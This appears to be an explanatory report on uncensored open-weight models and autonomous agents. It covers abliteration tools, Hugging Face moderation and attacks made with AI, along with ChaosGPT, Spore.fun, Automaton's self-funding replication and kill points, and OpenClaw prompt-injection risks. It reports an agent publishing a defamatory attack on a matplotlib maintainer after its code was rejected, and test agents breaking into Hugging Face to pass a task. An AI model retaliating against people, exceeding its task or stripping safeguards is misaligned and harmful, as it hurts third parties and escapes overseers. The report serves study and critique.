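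Neither number is exact. 10a Labs had an AI model sort the pages and didn't check its decisions against human judgement. Sokhansanj, who found 8,608 pages, included "roleplay" as a search term, which would also pick up models that nobody had altered to remove refusals.

10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that had altered models, and 61% of them had published only one. Just three accounts made 52% of the compressed versions, some of them at users' request. Most of the people who compress models don't alter any themselves, and 10a Labs found no sign that they coordinated with the people who do.

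Download figures are much harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues reported an average of 15,461 downloads per model, and nearly 20 million for the most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1. But that model is Mistral's own release, which the researchers counted as uncensored because it came without safeguards. Seven such original releases, from Mistral and from GPT-J's makers, account for about 40% of all downloads in the study. Only about 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads.

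A few altered models do reach a large audience. In June 2026 a listing on Hugging Face showed 2.77 million downloads for an uncensored version of one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The number of people who have it may be lower. Sokhansanj explains that the site doesn't publish downloads per user, and that someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time.

Every large family of open-weight models has altered versions. Meta's Llama is the most common source among Western models. Chinese models rose from 1% of new uploads in early 2024 to about half by mid-2025, which 10a Labs attributes to the popularity of Qwen rather than a preference for Chinese models. OpenAI's gpt-oss has hundreds of abliterated versions, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. Before deciding to release gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it as an attacker might, and the uploads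 show that this was the right thing to test.

### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but the company doesn't treat every model without refusals as a violation. In early October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber".

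Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another abliterated version of GLM-5.3 to users who accepted some conditions. Other people also advertised models on the site for offensive security work, including one whose makers said they had tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

A rule about what a model is designed for is hard to apply to abliterated models, because they will write the same code whatever their uploaders call them. Hugging Face could judge models by their descriptions, but uploaders could then write milder descriptions. Judging models by what they can do would mean removing thousands of them, many of which people use harmlessly. But the ransomware example suggests that the company isn't applying even the narrower rule, based on descriptions, consistently.

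This is partly because Hugging Face relies on user reports. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the site did not look for uncensored models itself. Only 16.5% of the uncensored models they found were labelled as not suitable for all audiences. 404 Media had earlier reported that the site had removed a model that imitated the singing voice of China's president, Xi Jinping, but kept similar models of Joe Biden.

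Removing more models from Hugging Face would have a limited effect on their availability. A third of the models in the study by Lin and colleagues were also on at least one of five other hosting sites. After 10a Labs had collected its data, one of the three busiest compressors disappeared from Hugging Face along with 936 compressed models, but copies remain in circulation. Many programmers don't use Hugging Face directly. Among programs on GitHub built to work with uncensored models, 43% mentioned Ollama, a separate service for downloading and running models, and 14% mentioned downloading from Hugging Face.

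The same thing has happened with image models. In 2025, after pressure from payment companies, the site Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Users then moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, gave Stokel-Walker a more modest argument for removing such models. He acknowledged that determined criminals can strip out a model's safeguards themselves, but said that offering the finished model to everybody is different. This seems right, although the difference has shrunk since Heretic reduced the work of stripping out safeguards to a few minutes.

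### Why people publish them

Weidmann objects to a few companies deciding what everyone else may ask. He told NPR that this "creates a stifling intellectual climate", and that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, their power would become permanent. He sees a model as a tool for finding and processing information, much like a search engine. He is working to keep Heretic available in case sites start removing abliterated models.

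The comparison with a search engine is reasonable for a chatbot that explains information already available in a library. It is less convincing for a model that writes a working program to break into a particular computer, because someone using a search engine would still have to write the program.

Security work is another reason. When Hugging Face started investigating the attack on its servers in July, the leading closed models refused to help analyse the malware. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, told NPR that police might use altered models to simulate terrorist attacks.

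Other people want privacy, since a model on their own computer doesn't send their questions to a company. Privacy doesn't require an uncensored model, but people often want both. Someone writing a violent novel, for example, may want a model that won't refuse to help, and may not want a record of their requests on someone else's server.

Fiction, much of it sexual, is a big part of the demand. Lin and colleagues examined uploaders' descriptions and found 3,446 models offered for sexual or otherwise adult role-play and 2,369 for adult storytelling, with some overlap. Only 413 were for offensive cybersecurity, but that figure could be too low because an uploader planning a crime would have good reason to leave that out of the description.

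Some individuals are also paid to make these models. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model from the creator of Dolphin, a popular family of altered models. 10a Labs found that volunteers had made and uploaded 73 further versions of the uncensored model.

Even people who know the technique well disagree about it. Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

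### Evidence of harm

The best evidence of harm from open models concerns sexual images. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, called open models the "tool of choice" for people producing images of child sexual abuse, because they run offline, where there is little chance to moderate them. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, told Tech Brew (2024) that open models such as Stable Diffusion produced much of the content behind the most clearly established harm. He thought the evidence on voice cloning and other scams was less settled. Moon (July 2026), in *Hugging Face Reportedly Plagued With AI Models Generating Adult Deepfakes*, reported that researchers were still finding models on Hugging Face that would make sexual images of people without their consent.

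These are image models, though, and many do harm because someone trained them to depict a particular person, not because someone removed their refusals. They are therefore a poor guide to the effects of the thousands of altered language models.

There is less evidence about language models. Lin and colleagues traced 52 commercial websites to uncensored models. Thirty-seven offered sexual role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users and ran two Dolphin models under names that hid their origin. Others had reported that it hosted role-play scenarios involving child sexual abuse. The service prohibited these scenarios and had begun removing them, but some users disguised them to avoid detection.

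The researchers also collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums, 32 of which concerned uncensored models. Some of these listings advertised services built on the models. In others, experienced users explained how to build a substitute for the hacking chatbots that criminals sell one another.

10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. But when two security professionals working with Lin and colleagues examined 229 such programs by hand, they judged only 14 (about 6%) to be designed for malicious services. The samples and definitions differ, so the real share could be anywhere between the two. A program's presence on GitHub also isn't evidence that anyone has used it against a victim. The 1,643 programs averaged about seven stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, so most probably had few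 users.

NPR reported that someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. It also reported that a user on a cybercrime forum who wanted AI to make scam calls got a recommendation for Heretic. These anecdotes suggest that people with bad intentions are interested in altered models, but neither documents a completed crime.

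#### The theft of personnel records in Taiwan

The most serious attack that people have linked to open AI systems took place in Taiwan from 1 to 4 July 2026. Dream, an Israeli security company, found that AI agents compromised 85 government accounts, copied more than 2,500 personnel records and moved on to a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies (summarised in Lagonsin, 2026, *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*). AI Incident Database's *Incident 1646* puts the number of records at more than 2,564.

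Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an incident and said its own monitoring had spotted unusual activity in July, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026). The ministry didn't attribute the attack to China, although Dream's account did. So the attack was real, but the finer details come from a company that sells protection against such attacks.

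The attack on Taiwan is weak evidence about altered models. TechRadar wrote that the attackers had used "eight open-source AI models", but *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026), citing the Financial Times, describes eight agents and a tool built from publicly available ones. The AI Incident Database names the components as Hermes and OpenClaw. Both are agent software that people can connect to many different models, open or closed. The attack shows what people can do with free agent software, but it doesn't establish that anyone had to remove a model's refusals first. The same applies to a break-in at Thailand's finance ministry that month. According to the AI Incident Database, the intruder left a Hermes agent working unattended.

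#### Attacks with ordinary models

OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a hacker who chose DeepSeek because other companies' safety controls blocked the use of their AI for cyberattacks. This is good evidence that refusals deter some attackers from using a product. But the AI's autonomous attacks failed at login barriers, and the hacker succeeded with conventional attacks carried out by hand.

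A much bigger theft took place in Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026, when a small group used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's models to break into nine government agencies and take hundreds of millions of records, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. The hackers didn't need weights or an uncensored model because, as OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) reports, they got past the models' safeguards.

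The comparison is somewhat unfair to closed models, because their misuse is easier to discover. Someone who runs an altered model at home leaves no records for a company to search. As with LLaMA, the short list of known crimes is therefore only weak evidence that few have occurred.

#### Warnings from security companies

Security companies tend to describe what could happen. In January 2026, Vicens reported in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* that researchers had found thousands of servers running open models outside the big companies' controls, hundreds of them with the safeguards removed. The researchers said that criminals could take over the servers to send spam or spread disinformation. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, said in November that frontier capability was now available to anyone, "regardless of intent,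 with no guardrails".

Frank Teruel of Arkose Labs, which also sells security products, made a narrower point in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). He said that leading AI companies can put filters in front of dangerous abilities, but that makers of open-weight models cannot, and that copies already downloaded will never have them. He is right about the copies, but the damage depends on what the models can do.

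Stokel-Walker reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote a working exploit for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that in a separate set of tests it complied with every harmful request after researchers removed its safety restrictions. Browser makers have usually fixed a flaw by the time it is widely known, so the people most at risk are those who haven't installed the update.

An open-weight model that could find new flaws, as Mythos did in the spring, would be far more dangerous. NPR, citing the *International AI Safety Report*, says open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. Altered versions would probably appear very soon after such a release, since one account in the 10a Labs survey used Heretic on models from 72 families in 79 days.

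## Agents launched to run without an owner

People who publish altered models usually leave others to run them. A few developers have gone further and started agents that they meant to leave running on their own. In the three best-known cases, people kept more control over the agents than the publicity suggested.

### ChaosGPT

In April 2023 an anonymous person used Auto-GPT, free software for running agents on OpenAI's models, to start an agent called ChaosGPT. The person gave it five goals, which were to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control people through manipulation, and attain immortality. The person also turned on a setting that let the agent act without asking for approval at each step, and posted a video of the session on YouTube.

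The agent searched the web for the most destructive weapons, found articles about the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear bomb ever tested, and saved a note about it. It started a second agent to help with the research, but that agent's model refused. It also posted threats on Twitter and gained thousands of followers before Twitter suspended the account later that month.

ChaosGPT never came close to obtaining a weapon, and posting messages seems to have been the most harmful thing it did. Its creator could have closed the program at any time, and OpenAI could have cancelled its API key. The episode is better evidence about people than about AI, since someone gave Auto-GPT deliberately destructive goals within weeks of its release.

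### Spore.fun

ChaosGPT's creator paid to run it. Marvin Tong and a team at the computing network Phala launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024 to try to make agents pay for themselves. Terminal of Truths, an AI account on X, had already persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to send it $50,000 in Bitcoin.

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, studied the experiment through four months of posts, blockchain records and two interviews with its developers. Each agent began by issuing a meme coin, a cryptocurrency with no purpose beyond speculation, and promoting it on X. The agent used the money this raised to pay for its computing. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce. The software copied the parent's settings, randomly changed some of them, such as how often to post, and started a child with its own wallet and coin. An agent that missed the target within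 a set time, such as 14 days, was supposed to shut itself down.

The agents ran in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot see inside. This was meant to stop anyone from reading an agent's keys or interfering with its decisions.

The original agent had 13 descendants, with two in the second generation (named Adam and Eve), six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By May 2025, only the original was still running. Its coin had a market value of $1.1 million, but its wallet held about $114,000. The gap matters because the rule for reproducing used the market value, which a small amount of buying can raise a lot.

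This money came from speculators who bought the coins hoping to sell them for more, and none of it came from useful work. Demand for Adam's and Eve's coins surged almost as soon as they existed. Other traders used bots to buy new coins the moment they appeared, which ruined early launches, and the developers rewrote the launch procedure twice to get around the bots. Hu and Rong reasonably ask whether agents that need this much protection are evolving in the wild at all.

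Adam and Eve had identical code but soon gave different answers about their offspring. Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its line, while Eve welcomed suggestions from the public. Hu and Rong attribute this to the different conversations stored in each agent's memory, not to any intention. Storing conversations also made the agents easy to manipulate, and people got one to repeat an insult by sending the insult to it over and over.

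Even on sealed processors, the agents were not independent. The developers had a kill switch that could shut down any of them. X could also suspend an agent's account, which would have cut it off from the people buying its coin.

### How Automaton works

On 17 February 2026, Sigil Wen, the founder of Conway Research, announced Automaton, an AI that he said "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", according to CryptoRank. The agent software is free, and Conway Research describes how it is supposed to work on its *Automaton* page.

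A person downloads the program and gives the agent a name and a first instruction. The software creates a cryptocurrency wallet and gets a key to Conway's services. It then runs in the usual loop of agent software, except that the model also receives the agent's bank balance at each turn. The model can run code, put up a website, register a web address or send a payment.

Each turn costs money because the agent pays for the model and the machine it runs on. It pays in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to stay worth one dollar each. It is supposed to earn them by selling something, such as a web service, to people or other agents. Between turns, a separate program checks the agent's balance and puts it in one of four states. An agent with enough money uses a leading model. When funds run low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. In the "critical" state, it does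 as little as possible while looking for income, and at zero it stops.

An agent that does well can start a copy of itself by renting another virtual machine, sending money to a new wallet and writing the copy's first instruction. This copies the agent software but not the model weights. Both agents send their requests to the same models, including Claude and GPT, which run on computers that neither agent controls.

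The agent can also rewrite its own code while running. The software records every change for the creator to inspect and protects a few files, including three laws that every child agent inherits. The first forbids harming people, deceiving them or breaking into systems, even if the agent has to stop running as a result. The second requires it to earn its living through honest work. The third forbids it from misrepresenting what it does, but also tells it to guard its reasoning and strategy against manipulation by strangers.

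Automaton depends on people more than its slogan implies. A person starts the first agent and tells it what to do, and the software includes a command for adding funds to the agent's wallet.

### Who counted the agents

Two days after the announcement, Wen said in an interview that thousands of automatons were already running. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), his evidence was that they kept contacting GitHub to check for a newer version of the program. These checks show that people had installed the software, but not that the agents were earning anything or that one agent had started another.

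Wen also said that each time he added $1,000 in server credits, agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his credit cards trying to keep up. He offered this as a sign of demand. It also suggests that the founder was paying at least some of the costs of agents that were supposed to pay for themselves.

Nancy (2026), in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course*, an article for the cryptocurrency news site PANews, soon reported a larger figure, saying without a source that Automaton had "over 18,000 registered agents" within days. The number probably came from a public registry on Base, the blockchain where automatons record their identities. The registry numbers all agents in a single series, regardless of who made them. QuickNode's *Agent #18066* describes an agent running on Conway, but its *Agent #18739* (2026), which shows a registration on 21 February,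 describes an agent for processing blockchain data and doesn't mention Conway. If someone took the latest registry number as Automaton's total, they counted everyone else's agents too.

Later figures make 18,000 even less plausible. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found about 51,000 agents from all makers on the Base registry by 13 May, but only 26.9% of them, roughly 13,700, had a valid registration file. That is fewer than Automaton alone was supposed to have in February. People had also registered many agents in batches. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), a survey of the same registries across 26 blockchains, warns that a system can have many registered identities without anyone using it.

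The true number of automatons could still have been in the thousands that spring, as Wen said, but nobody independent seems to have checked.

### What the agents earned

There seems to be no public count of how many automatons were still running in late 2026, or how many ever earned more than they cost. The available accounts of individual agents are discouraging.

One user ran an agent for 14 days and posted the results on the project's GitHub page. The programmer vmxd reports in *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real* that it completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on model use and earned nothing. vmxd doesn't name the software but describes it in almost the same words as Conway's page. The agent set itself goals such as "Create live proposal batch #265" and wrote sales proposals for customers who did not exist. vmxd thought the program was well built, but that its makers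 had solved only spending, the easy half of the problem.

Another account, Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent*, appeared under the name of an agent called Fortune Cat. It says that the agent had run on Conway's servers for more than 230 hours and had about $7.61 left. The agent had started 371 child agents, none of which was still running. Most were apparently temporary workers for single tasks, so they are a poor example of a growing family of agents. The article lists several ways of making money that "actually work" but gives no earnings, and it ends with a request for tips.

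These are only two agents, and people whose agents made money might have kept quiet. Wen said he was vague about which strategies worked because an agent with a profitable trading method, like a human trader, has no reason to advertise it. This is plausible for a few agents, but the secrecy makes it impossible to check his claim that some were profitable.

A better-documented experiment had similar results. *OpenLife* (2026) describes a group of agents that researchers left running for months on an allowance. One of them, sami, reported in a blog post under its own name that it had spent $2,370 in 79 days, or $30 a day, and earned $50. All five channels it had used to look for work or readers had failed within the first 40 days. Around day 85 a stranger paid $5 for a book of its essays, which the researchers call the first income any of their agents earned outside an assigned task.

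*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on whether such agents are feasible, cites a more successful case, in which an agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, or about ten cents a post. The paper argues that all the technical parts of a self-funding, self-copying agent already exist. This seems right for the payments and rented servers, but the agents have lacked customers.

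Models have improved since February, so these failures may not be a good guide to what agents can do now. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), an August test in which models ran a simulated online shop for a year, only ten of 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. Two of those ran out of money on day 17, before they received any revenue. But the simulation provided a market, which Automaton's agents had to find for themselves.

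Agents also still waste much of what they spend. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models money to buy information for clients. Nine fell for a dishonest seller's trap at least once. The estimated waste ranged from $21 of every $100 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to almost $71 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. A business with high enough margins can survive such losses, but an agent earning ten cents at a time probably can't.

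### Who could switch an automaton off

Automaton stops when its balance reaches zero, but this isn't a safety measure, because an agent that made money by fraud would keep running until somebody cut off something it needed.

Conway could stop most automatons, however much money they had, by refusing their model requests or shutting down their virtual machines. An unsigned OKX post, *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, explains that anyone can copy the agent software but that the services behind it are closed. Agents send their model requests to Conway's server, which holds the access keys and forwards the requests. Conway also keeps the accounts, checks the payments and provides the virtual machines.

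A company that makes the models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, could cancel Conway's API keys, which would force every automaton using that company's models to switch to another company's. Stopping a single agent would be harder, because all the requests arrive through Conway.

Someone who starts an agent on their own computer can turn it off. Conway lets agents rent servers without a human account or proof of identity, so the company may be able to stop an agent without knowing who started it.

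The wallet is the least useful place to intervene. Anyone with its private key can spend the money without a bank's approval. The issuers of the main stablecoins can freeze coins at a particular address, but an agent could keep using credits it had already bought. Whoever controls the machine the agent runs on can probably also find the key there and empty the wallet.

All of this assumes that the agent uses Conway. The licence lets anyone change the software, and a skilled programmer could connect it to an open-weight model on servers rented elsewhere. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a program that pays in Bitcoin for servers from a commercial marketplace and sets up copies of itself on them. The companies renting out the servers could shut down any copies they found, but no single company could stop every copy.

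### The case for building autonomous agents in public

Wen expects agents to eventually outnumber people as models become cheaper to run. He accepts that this could go wrong, for instance if agents waste their users' money or flood websites with content to collect payments. He argues that autonomy is safer if people develop it openly, where others can watch how it changes, than if a company develops it privately.

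Others defended the experiment on different grounds. Wei Dai, a research partner at the investment firm 1kx, said it was futile to tell people what not to build, and that critics should instead shape the platforms such agents run on. Nader Dabit, a former developer relations director at Eigen Labs, said the cryptocurrency industry needed more experiments like this even if Automaton itself failed.

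Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, replied to Wen on 19 February: "Bro, this is wrong." ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes his main objection, that lengthening the "feedback distance" between people and AI is bad for the world. He meant that the longer an agent works without anyone checking its results, the less chance people have to correct it. He said that for now "you're generating slop instead of solving useful problems for people". He thought that once AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, the same approach would maximise the risk of an irreversible disaster.

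The first part of this claim has held up well. The agent that wrote hundreds of unwanted sales documents had no customer to tell it to stop, and another needed 2,000 posts to earn $200. The second part is a forecast about stronger systems, so agents that can't pay for a small server are little evidence for or against it.

Nancy reports that Buterin also pointed out that agents relying on models from OpenAI and Anthropic are hardly sovereign. That is a fair criticism of Wen's advertising, but the same dependence makes today's automatons fairly easy to stop.

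*When AI Earns Its Own Existence*, by the AI safety group COAI Research, focuses on the three laws. Applying terms such as "harm" and "genuine value" takes judgement, so an agent that can follow the laws can also interpret them to suit itself. The agent's own software protects the file that contains them, and the agent can rewrite most of that software. COAI found no outside tests of whether agents obey the laws, particularly when they are about to run out of money.

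COAI considers that last situation the most dangerous. Conway says that an agent without income stops because of "physics", but COAI replies that the designers chose this incentive, and that it gives an agent a reason to break the rules just when it is most desperate. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, though otherwise sympathetic to the project, also expressed unease that the design goal was survival rather than finishing a task.

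None of the accounts of individual automatons describes an agent turning to crime as its money ran out. The agent in vmxd's article only produced more paperwork. But OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face to get a passing score, though many recognised that the attack was outside their task. Their training had rewarded cheating, so the comparison is imperfect, but the break-in is still a good reason not to rely on written rules alone. COAI itself says that current versions of Automaton probably can't do serious harm, and that it is concerned about where the design leads.

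COAI also rejects the idea that the market will keep agents useful to people by driving customers away from harmful ones. This works only while the customers are human, and Wen plans for agents to trade with one another. So far there is little sign of agents supporting themselves financially through such trade.

Publishing the code has done some of what Wen hoped. A stranger was able to read the program, find another user's results and explain publicly why the agent earned nothing. But anyone can also delete the three laws and run the rest. Outsiders can learn little from the code about the agents in operation, which run on a closed service under instructions to guard their strategy. Bankless suggested testing the idea in controlled settings, which would keep the benefit of public research without releasing unsupervised agents to seek money. If the project's safety depends on public scrutiny,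 Conway could start by publishing how many agents are running, what they earn and who pays the costs their earnings don't cover.

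## OpenClaw and the agent that attacked a volunteer programmer

Automatons normally depended on Conway's servers, so Conway could stop them. OpenClaw is free agent software that people run on their own machines. Peter Steinberger, the Austrian programmer who wrote it, deliberately published it as a personal assistant and has no way to switch it off. He did not intend an agent running on it to attack a stranger's reputation, and the person who started that agent says they didn't either.

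### From weekend project to OpenClaw

The program first appeared on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for reaching an AI assistant through WhatsApp. It became CLAWDIS in December, Clawdbot on 2 January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. Steinberger explained in *Introducing OpenClaw* that Anthropic's lawyers had politely objected to a pun on "Claude", and that he and other users had picked "Moltbot" in a chaotic online discussion at five in the morning.

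By the time of the last change, the project had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, and its website had drawn 2 million visitors in one week. In February, Scott Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the software had reached hundreds of thousands of personal computers, but he gave no source for the figure.

United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026) says OpenClaw made agents usable by anyone who could type a WhatsApp message, whereas earlier tools had required users to write code. This is more accurate for using an agent than for installing one. Willison found the rapid adoption remarkable partly because of "the friction involved in setting it up".

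### What OpenClaw leaves to its users

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, links the user's chosen model to chat apps, a browser and other services. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an agent can read and write files, use email and calendars, run coding tools, post on social networks and spend its user's money. The user decides which of these to allow, and whether the agent runs in a sandbox or can work with the computer's ordinary files.

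The agent's memory and personality are stored in text files that anyone can read and edit. The most important is SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character and values. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the agent reads this file at the start of every session. It can also rewrite the file, and the default version includes the line "This file is yours to evolve." After a few weeks, an agent may be following instructions that its user never wrote.

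Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* describes the main security problem using Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta". An agent is at risk when it has access to private data, reads material from strangers and can send messages to the outside world. In an attack called prompt injection, a stranger hides an instruction in a web page or message, and the model may follow it as if it came from the user, for example by sending out private files. Access to an email account alone creates all three conditions, because the account holds private messages, accepts mail from anyone and lets the agent reply.

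Palo Alto Networks, a security company, added the agent's memory as a fourth condition. An agent may save a stranger's instruction in its files and act on it much later, when the user is unlikely to connect the action to the instruction.

Users can also install add-ons, called skills, that other people write. Cisco's AI security team tested one and found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge. The team said the site distributing the skills did not check them well enough. We can't tell from one skill how common bad ones were, but anyone who installed a skill was relying on a stranger's code as well as on the model.

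If a user leaves the gateway reachable from the internet without a proper login, strangers may be able to give the agent commands and use everything it has access to. This misconfiguration is much like the open connection in Anthropic's tests, except that the person responsible may be a home user with no security training.

Shambaugh quotes Dania Durnas, a writer at the security company Aikido, who called making OpenClaw fully safe a lost cause because "It's only useful when it's dangerous." This is too pessimistic about partial measures. An agent that needs permission to publish can still find and fix faults in code, and that restriction alone could have prevented the attack on Shambaugh.

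### Moltbook's open database

On 28 January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum where only agents were supposed to post, while humans read. He had built it with AI's help. Researchers at the security company Wiz soon found that its database was open to anyone on the internet.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that outsiders could read and change all the platform's data. The exposed data included 1.5 million keys that identified agents to the site, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Fortune (2026) put the number of messages in the thousands. Wiz immediately alerted Moltbook, which fixed the fault.

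Letting outsiders change data was probably more dangerous than letting them read it. Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, said that "every account on Moltbook could be hijacked with a single API call", meaning one request from a program. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* adds that outsiders could edit existing posts and insert hidden instructions. Agents with access to their users' files and email were reading those posts, so a single altered post could have reached many private computers. Wiz established that this was possible but did not find that anyone had done it.

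The database also undermined Moltbook's claims about its size. Only 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. Nagli noted that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program, so the 1.5 million figure, like the registry numbers people had quoted for Automaton, was not a reliable count of working agents.

Many of the posts may not have come from agents. The site had no way to tell an agent from a person running a script, and Nagli concluded that it was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". An early study from Tsinghua University, which Shambaugh cites, estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity. In February Moltbook added a test meant to keep humans out.

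Moltbook's mistake caused this exposure, which affected everyone who had connected an agent to the site. OpenClaw users could have avoided it only by keeping their agents off Moltbook, since better settings would not have prevented it.

### A declined contribution

Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month. Like many such projects, it had been receiving a large number of poor contributions written with AI, so the maintainers required every code change to involve a human who understood it.

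In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent that called itself MJ Rathbun used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun to propose a small change that would make the library faster. The agent was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue", a label maintainers use for tasks they set aside for newcomers (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to code it, because he wanted a beginner to learn from it. He closed the agent's request.

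On 11 February the agent published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the internet for personal information about him. In the post, it accused him of prejudice against AI and said he had acted out of insecurity, to protect "his little fiefdom". It also presented invented details as facts. The agent then linked to the post in the matplotlib discussion.

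A second post listed what the agent had supposedly learned, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The agent later apologised in the discussion and on its blog, but it left the original attack online and kept offering code to other projects.

Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He knew that the writer was an agent, understood how OpenClaw worked and had removed much of his personal information from the internet. He spent hours that day drafting a reply. Even so, he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally when people had followed a link straight to its blog. His estimate is a rough impression, but it suggests that the post persuaded some readers who hadn't seen the original discussion.

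Ars Technica, a technology news site, then published an article about the incident with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had fabricated. The site admitted this and withdrew the article. Meanwhile, the maintainers looked at the proposed change again and decided that the gain in speed depended too much on the particular machine for them to have accepted the code from anyone.

### What the operator told the agent

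About six days after the attack, the person running MJ Rathbun came forward anonymously. The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

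The operator had told the agent to find faults in science-related projects, fix them and submit the changes. The operator also told it to set itself reminders to check GitHub for replies and look for more projects. It was also told to set up a website and blog frequently about its work, which saved the operator from reading its messages. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

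The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md file, which began by describing the agent as important and a "scientific programming God". Other lines instructed it to have strong opinions, support free speech and not "let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the file told the agent not to be an asshole or leak private information, and added: "Everything else is fair game."

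Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary the file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks people often use to get around a model's training and make it misbehave. But its instructions weren't neutral. They told the agent that it was a god, that it should push back and that almost anything was allowed, which gave it a fairly clear approach to disagreements. The file contained nothing about when to accept a maintainer's decision.

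It isn't certain who wrote all of these lines. Some have spelling mistakes typical of a hurried person, while others read like AI writing. The operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech were added or changed, and said that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. The file included an instruction for the agent to tell its user about any changes, but the operator, who sent replies of five to ten words, may not have been paying much attention.

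### What the operator knew, and for how long

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. The operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the surrounding sentences make it fairly clear that a "not" is missing. The operator said their only response to the agent's reports of criticism was "you should act more professional".

So the operator knew soon after the attack that something had gone wrong, even if they had known nothing beforehand. They still let the agent run for six more days and never explained why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

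The agent gave a slightly different account in a GitHub comment, writing that after the incident its operator had told it to work things out with maintainers and not waste effort arguing. This goes beyond the single remark the operator reported. However, the agent also seemed to say that it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh advised against relying on its account.

GitHub's records are better evidence of how the agent worked. Shambaugh and a reader, Robert Lehmann, used them to reconstruct 59 hours of continuous activity, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent acted at regular intervals day and night, and published the attack about eight hours in. A person could hardly have kept this up by hand. But the records can't rule out that the operator sent a short message during those hours telling the agent to retaliate.

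Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. These are one person's judgements, and he was the post's target, but he set out the evidence for each possibility. The apology and the lack of further attacks are evidence against deliberate trolling, but outsiders cannot check the operator's statement, the SOUL.md file or the private messages.

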